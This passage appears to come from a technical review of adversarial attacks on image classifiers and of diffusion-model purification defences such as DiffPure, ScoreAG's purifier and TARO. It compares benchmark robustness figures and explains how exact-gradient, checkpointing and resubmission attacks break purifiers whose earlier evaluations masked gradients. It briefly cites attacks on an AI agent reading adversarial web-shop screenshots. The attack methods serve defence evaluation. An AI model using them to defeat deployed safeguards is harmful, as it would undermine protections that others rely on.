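Kollovieh and colleagues suggest using ScoreAG's synthesised images for adversarial training, but they didn't train a classifier on them. Raters rejected the intended class for 30% of these images, so training on them without checking their labels would teach the classifier many wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in norm-bounded training can also create invalid images.

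Computation is another obstacle. ScoreAG needs 79 seconds to transform one ImageNet photograph, so a million images would take one A100 processor about two and a half years. Adversarial training also needs new attack images as the classifier changes.

### Generated images in norm-bounded training

Diffusion models already play a large part in adversarial training, but they generate ordinary labelled images rather than adversarial ones, with no guidance from the classifier. The training program then attacks these images with PGD inside the usual norm ball. This gives the classifier more images to learn from without widening the set of changes it learns to resist.

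Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses a diffusion model's internal features as a training signal, which improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

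The adversarial training methods that Kollovieh and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 use some generated images as training data. ScoreAG's generator belongs to a family of diffusion models that is common in such training. Training on generated images evidently doesn't protect a classifier against generated images that are guided to fool it.

### Benchmark figures in 2026

Norm-bounded robustness itself remains unsolved. For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255, the highest robust accuracy is the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024, unless a newer leaderboard entry has passed it. *Auto-ART*, from April 2026, still treats a 2023 model with 70.69% as the state of the art. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that scaling current methods up to human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

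ImageNet tests usually allow only half as large a change, 4/255. The strongest of the four networks in Reznik and colleagues' November 2026 study, a Swin-L, has a clean accuracy of 79.7% and scores 62.3% under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The ImageNet network by Peng and colleagues, whose accuracy ScoreAG reduced to 4.1%, scored 59.1% under APGDT, so it isn't far behind the best.

Higher scores on these benchmarks may not bring classifiers closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation across their 17 additional networks between accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and agreement with people, though with so few networks they could have missed a moderate one.

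## What the attacks show about purification by diffusion models

Purification changes the classifier's input rather than the classifier itself. A generative model first turns the picture into a similar but more probable one, and the classifier then labels the result. The defender hopes that this removes the adversarial change. Since the defender can't tell which pictures an attacker has altered, every picture has to go through the model, which may spoil ordinary photographs.

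### Two ways to purify a picture

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs the noising process partway and then reverses it:

1. Replace the input x with √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises.
2. Run the reverse equation from that noise level down to zero.
3. Classify the result.

For CIFAR-10 images attacked within 8/255, the noising stops at t = 0.1, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. The usual schedule then gives the image a weight of about 0.95 and the noise a weight of 0.32. The standard deviation of the noise is more than five times the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel value, so the noise hides faint speckle but leaves the outline of a horse visible. ADP, a 2021 purifier by Jongmin Yoon and colleagues, also uses a score network and small amounts of noise.

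ScoreAG's purifier starts from pure noise and runs the whole reverse process. It works like the transformation attack without the push towards a wrong label, and without a class label, since the defender doesn't know the class. At each step it follows

∇ log p(xₜ) + s_x · ∇ log p(x_adv | xₜ)

where x_adv is the input and the second term pulls the one-step prediction towards it. On CIFAR-10, Kollovieh and colleagues use 72 steps and an s_x of 10. They argue that ADP and DiffPure can correct only some adversarial features because they add so little noise, while running the whole process gives more flexibility.

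The two designs have more in common than this suggests. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula for the chance that a purifier like DiffPure turns x into x̂, which is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / 2(1 − α))

(Strictly, x here includes the added noise.) ScoreAG's guided score targets p(x̂) · exp(−s_x‖x̂ − x‖² / 2). Both therefore balance how probable the output is against how close it stays to the input, and α/(1 − α) has the same role as s_x. At t = 0.1, α/(1 − α) is about 8.6, but ScoreAG also divides its scale by the noise level, so this value isn't directly comparable to s_x.

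### How much of the input to keep

A small example shows why the balance matters. Suppose two numbers describe a picture, one for the object's shape and one for the amount of a certain speckle. Among natural pictures, both average zero, but shape has a variance of 1 and speckle only 0.01. If the model is exact and both numbers follow bell curves, a purifier with scale s keeps, on average, a fraction sv/(1 + sv) of each number in the input, where v is that number's variance.

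| Scale s | Shape kept | Speckle kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

Purification loses the object when guidance is too weak and brings back the speckle when it is too strong. Kollovieh and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10. At s_x = 0, the output does not depend on the input, so accuracy equals random guessing. Accuracy rises with s_x, levels off at about s_x = 10, and falls at higher values as the purified images start to reproduce the adversarial change.

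DiffPure's noise level involves the same trade-off. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports ImageNet tests in which adding noise up to t = 0.125 instead of t = 0.1 generally made purification more robust but lowered accuracy on clean images.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Kollovieh and colleagues put each purifier in front of a Wide ResNet that had not been adversarially trained. Without a purifier, APGDT with perturbations of up to 8/255 and ScoreAG's transformation attack both reduce the accuracy of this kind of network to 0%.

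| Purifier | Clean | APGD, ℓ∞ | APGD, ℓ2 | APGDT, ℓ∞ | APGDT, ℓ2 | ScoreAG's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.09% | – | – | 85.45% | – | – |
| DiffPure | 89.02% | 87.72% | 88.46% | 88.30% | 88.18% | 88.57% |
| ScoreAG | 93.93% | 91.34% | 92.13% | 90.25% | 90.89% | 90.74% |

(The table in the paper labels the last column as transformation, while the text says that the attack was synthesis.)

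DiffPure's accuracy is nearly the same on attacked and unattacked images. Most of its errors come from the purification itself, which causes some ordinary photographs to be misclassified. ScoreAG's purifier causes fewer of these errors, but the attacks lower its accuracy by two to four points.

### An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier

These figures depend on a condition that Kollovieh and colleagues call "preprocessor-blackbox". The attacker knows the classifier but not that a purifier processes its inputs first, so the attack uses only the classifier's gradients. The experiment therefore tests whether a pattern made for the classifier alone still works when a purifier is added.

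The same table includes adversarially trained classifiers, which keep only 68% to 72% accuracy under ℓ∞ APGDT. But the attacker had full access to those classifiers, which had no preprocessor. The gap between 72% and 90% therefore doesn't show that purification is the better defence, and Kollovieh and colleagues attribute it to the preprocessor-blackbox setting. A comparable test would evaluate the adversarially trained classifiers on images made against an ordinary network.

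*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter, using screenshots of web shops that an AI agent has to read. The agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise when the attacker didn't know the defence, but fell to 8.3% and 12.1% when the attacker did. Compression and noise are much cruder than a diffusion model, and the test used only 60 pages.

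Kollovieh and colleagues reply that real-world attackers are more likely to be unaware of the purifier. That is plausible for a company that keeps its system private, and some evidence suggests that gradients matter a great deal. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) ran the gradient-free Square attack against DiffPure, which kept 82.81% accuracy. However, DiffPure's code and the diffusion models it uses are public, so an attacker who suspects a purifier can build a copy to practise on.

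The condition doesn't affect the results on common corruptions, a standard set of disturbances such as blur, fog and noise, because these don't change in response to a defence. ScoreAG's purifier raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 75.56% to 83.47%, and DiffPure raised it to 81.85%. ScoreAG improved classifiers with adversarial training by less than one percentage point. DiffPure made two of them less accurate, probably because removing image details hurt accuracy more than repairing the corruption helped.

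### How randomness and long chains hide weakness

An attacker who knows about the purifier wants the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the original pixels, and computing it means backpropagating through every denoising step. Kang and colleagues point out that DiffPure applies a deep network hundreds of times, so the whole system has thousands of layers. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, less than 0.003% of it is left, and if each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Storing every step's intermediate results also takes too much memory, as in other diffusion-based attacks.

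For years, researchers avoided the memory problem with approximations. The crudest, known as BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works against JPEG compression but not against diffusion models. Compression returns almost the same picture, while a diffusion purifier makes substantial changes even to clean images. The gradient is then wrong for the actual system, so the attack's failure is not evidence that the defense is robust.

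Checkpointing gives the exact gradient while storing only the intermediate images, because it recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured constant memory use and about twice the running time. They used it on an older kind of purifier with 1,500 steps, whereas the standard method ran out of memory after 150.

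Attackers also have to deal with randomness, because a diffusion purifier draws new noise each time it runs. The same input therefore gives different outputs, and the gradient from one run applies only to that run. Attackers reduce this variation by averaging the gradient over many runs, often 20.

Purification is random, so an image's measured robustness also depends on how many times it is purified and how the results are counted. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier in 30% of its purifications. A test that purifies it once will count it as robust 70% of the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender instead purifies it a hundred times and takes a majority vote, the classification will almost always be right. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a single purification underestimates the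 danger from attackers who resubmit.

### Robust accuracy when the attacker knows

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against an informed attacker in their original paper. They approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Kang and colleagues cut this to 46.88%. They computed gradients segment by segment, much as in checkpointing, and added a second loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from the partly noised ones. This loss applies at many intermediate steps, so part of the gradient has a much shorter path. On ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with purification fell from 40.93% to 28.13%. Their attack is also called DiffAttack, like the one by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, but it is a norm-bounded attack on purifiers and doesn't use a diffusion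 model to make its images look natural.

Later evaluations found that earlier tests had both understated and overstated DiffPure's robustness. Du and colleagues reran Kang and colleagues' attack and purified each final image 50 times. DiffPure's accuracy rose to 61.57%, apparently because the original procedure could count a success as soon as one random purification failed. Du and colleagues' own attack, which used exact gradients, reduced accuracy to 42.75% with the same 50 purifications. Kassis and colleagues found faults in every earlier checkpointing program they examined, including one where rounding made the score network run at slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward passes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had also used exact gradients and reported 62.11% accuracy for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues obtained 48.05%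 with the corrected program, still using only one purification per test.

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, within 8/255 | Purifications per test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the purifier (APGDT) | not stated | 88.30% |
| Purifier treated as doing nothing (BPDA) | 50, averaged | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method | 1 | 70.64% |
| Kang and colleagues, as first reported | 1 | 46.88% |
| Kang and colleagues, rechecked | 50, averaged | 61.57% |
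| Du and colleagues, exact gradients | 50, averaged | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradients | 10, majority vote | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradients | 10, any failure counts | 17.19% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier for their two rows and only 256 images, while Du and colleagues used 510. Still, the two most careful estimates of accuracy for an averaged or majority answer are both about 40%, far below the adversarially trained classifiers' 68% to 72%. The ranking in Kollovieh and colleagues' table therefore reverses once the attacker has full access to both kinds of defence.

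The 17.19% should be read with more caution, because the attack tries ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first failure, which gives it as many as 1,000 chances per image. With 1,000 chances, an image that fails in one purification out of 500 would be counted as broken 86% of the time. Counting failures this way fairly represents the risk to a spam filter that lets people retry without limit, but not to a login system that blocks a user after ten attempts.

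Attacks have reduced the accuracy of other purifiers by similar amounts. GDMP, which adds guidance towards the input to DiffPure's procedure, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) when the attack used fuller gradients instead of BPDA. ADP's accuracy was 85.45% in the ScoreAG experiments but 37.27% in *TARO* (2026), where Wesego and Rooshenas compare informed attacks. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a purifier with nine steps reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but it could process only 16 images a day on an A100 processor.

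Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. People trusted purification because its output should always be a probable natural image, which is true only if the score network is accurate on the inputs it receives. Like other neural networks, the score network is vulnerable to adversarial inputs. An attack with exact gradients can steer it into producing a picture that the classifier gets wrong, so the adversarial pattern doesn't need to survive purification. Their theorem describes this as an attack on the network's parameters, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

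### A purifier like ScoreAG's

Kollovieh et al. report no test of their purifier against an attacker who knows about it. They write that the purifier applies only to the preprocessor-blackbox setting, because computing the gradients of the generative process efficiently is an open problem. That was reasonable in 2023, but Du et al. and Kassis et al. have since computed such gradients through far longer chains than ScoreAG's 72 steps.

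The nearest available evidence concerns MimicDiffusion, another purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues reduced this to 25.78% when the label was decided by majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure.

Their explanation for the original figure also applies to ScoreAG's design. In DiffPure, the input's pixels enter the chain directly, but in MimicDiffusion they enter only through the guidance term. That term is already a gradient, so an attacker has to take the gradient of a gradient. Standard software doesn't keep the information needed for this unless the user asks for it. Without that information, the attack program runs without an error message but has no useful direction to follow, so the defence looks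 almost perfect.

ScoreAG's purifier may be more robust than MimicDiffusion, since the details of their guidance differ. But until someone tests it the same way, its 90% isn't evidence of robustness to an informed attacker.

### Replies and newer purifiers

Majority voting is the simplest improvement, and Kassis and colleagues recommend it. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45% in their test, but it requires purifying every picture several times. They also suggest giving the purifier private random dynamics that an attacker can't reproduce, as long as this doesn't merely hide the gradients again.

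Other groups have designed purifiers to withstand informed attacks, but their evaluations vary in strength. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses AutoAttack with full gradients, since the usual version overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences. *NADD* (2026) uses approximate gradients because exact ones take too much computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and gives the attacker the random seed, which makes the test easier to interpret, but its attack uses BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives reason to distrust BPDA for purifiers that change the image a lot.

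The purifier CLIPure uses repeated optimisation to purify the internal features of the image model CLIP. An appendix to *CLIPure* (2025) attributes the method's apparent resistance to gradient attacks mainly to a programming detail that breaks the chain of computations. The break leaves out second derivatives, a problem that also affected MimicDiffusion.

TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, is the strongest recent reply. It doesn't run the reverse process. It repeatedly adds noise to the picture at a high and a low level, lets the diffusion model predict the clean image from each, and moves the picture towards

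u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where u_c is the prediction from the high noise level and u_f the one from the low level. The first is smooth and contains little of the adversarial pattern, while the second keeps more detail. With γ = 1.5, the target goes beyond u_f and exaggerates the detail that u_c lacks. A variant, TARO-AA, adds a second network that has learned what adversarial changes typically look like.

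| Attack on CIFAR-10 | TARO | TARO-AA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD within 8/255, gradient through one step | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack, gradient through the whole process | 71.09% | 87.50% |

Plain TARO's accuracy fell 17 points when the attacker used the whole process, so incomplete gradients had made it look considerably more robust than it was. Its remaining accuracy of 71.09% is still much better than DiffPure's 40% and about level with adversarial training. TARO-AA lost no accuracy, which could mean that it is robust or that its gradients are still misleading. The second test used only 128 images. TARO-AA's extra network learned from generated attacks, so a new kind of attack might get past it. Raising the limit on the attack until the image is destroyed would be a useful check, because accuracy has to collapse at some point if the attack is working. An independent team's attempt to break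 TARO-AA would be more informative.

### Images that are already probable

Purification relies on the adversarial change being improbable. In the two-number example, a scale of 10 removed 91% of the speckle because natural pictures hardly vary in speckle. If the attacker changes the shape instead, the same purifier keeps 91% of the change. A photograph of a tiger shark without its small fish is probable, so a purifier would not be expected to put the fish back. Purification also can't help with an image whose true class has changed, since a good purifier would preserve the new class.

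By this reasoning, ScoreAG's attack should be hard to purify, because its images are supposed to stay within the region that a diffusion model considers realistic. Yet ScoreAG's own purifier restored accuracy to 90.74%, and DiffPure restored it to 88.57%. The attack may leave faint, improbable patterns in the image, as one would expect when an ordinary classifier's gradient guides it. Or the images may be probable, but the classifier's errors may occupy such small regions that randomly redrawing the fine detail almost always moves the image out of them. In either case, the changes that fooled the classifier were mostly to fragile details rather than content. This fits the small distances in the CIFAR benchmark, where the median was close to the usual ℓ2 limit.

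Kassis and colleagues tested a different kind of unrestricted attack, which passes the image through a series of blurring filters. The filters have separate weights for each pixel, but neighbouring pixels change together. The attack has no norm limit, but it must keep the LPIPS distance below 0.05. Smooth changes survive DiffPure's noise much better than speckle does. With a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on three ImageNet classifiers. The norm-bounded attack left 39.45% accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier didn't help, as accuracy fell to 0.78%.

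This attacker knew about the purifier, so the result doesn't show what natural-looking changes achieve without that knowledge. Kassis and colleagues also took the LPIPS limit from earlier work and didn't ask people to label the images, though a distance this small is unlikely to change the class of most images.

TARO-AA kept 90.10% accuracy on 64 images under the same low-frequency attack that reduced DiffPure to 0%. It kept 94.7% on images made to defeat DiffPure. So smooth changes don't defeat every purifier, at least when the attack has to work through TARO-AA's optimisation or transfer from another purifier.

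None of these experiments covers images like the one with the missing fish. Kollovieh and colleagues report no purification results for ImageNet, where their attack makes its largest changes to content. A simple test would be to purify the ImageNet images that fooled a classifier, have people confirm that each still shows its original class, and compare the recovery rate for images that lost or gained an object with the rate for images that changed only in fine texture.
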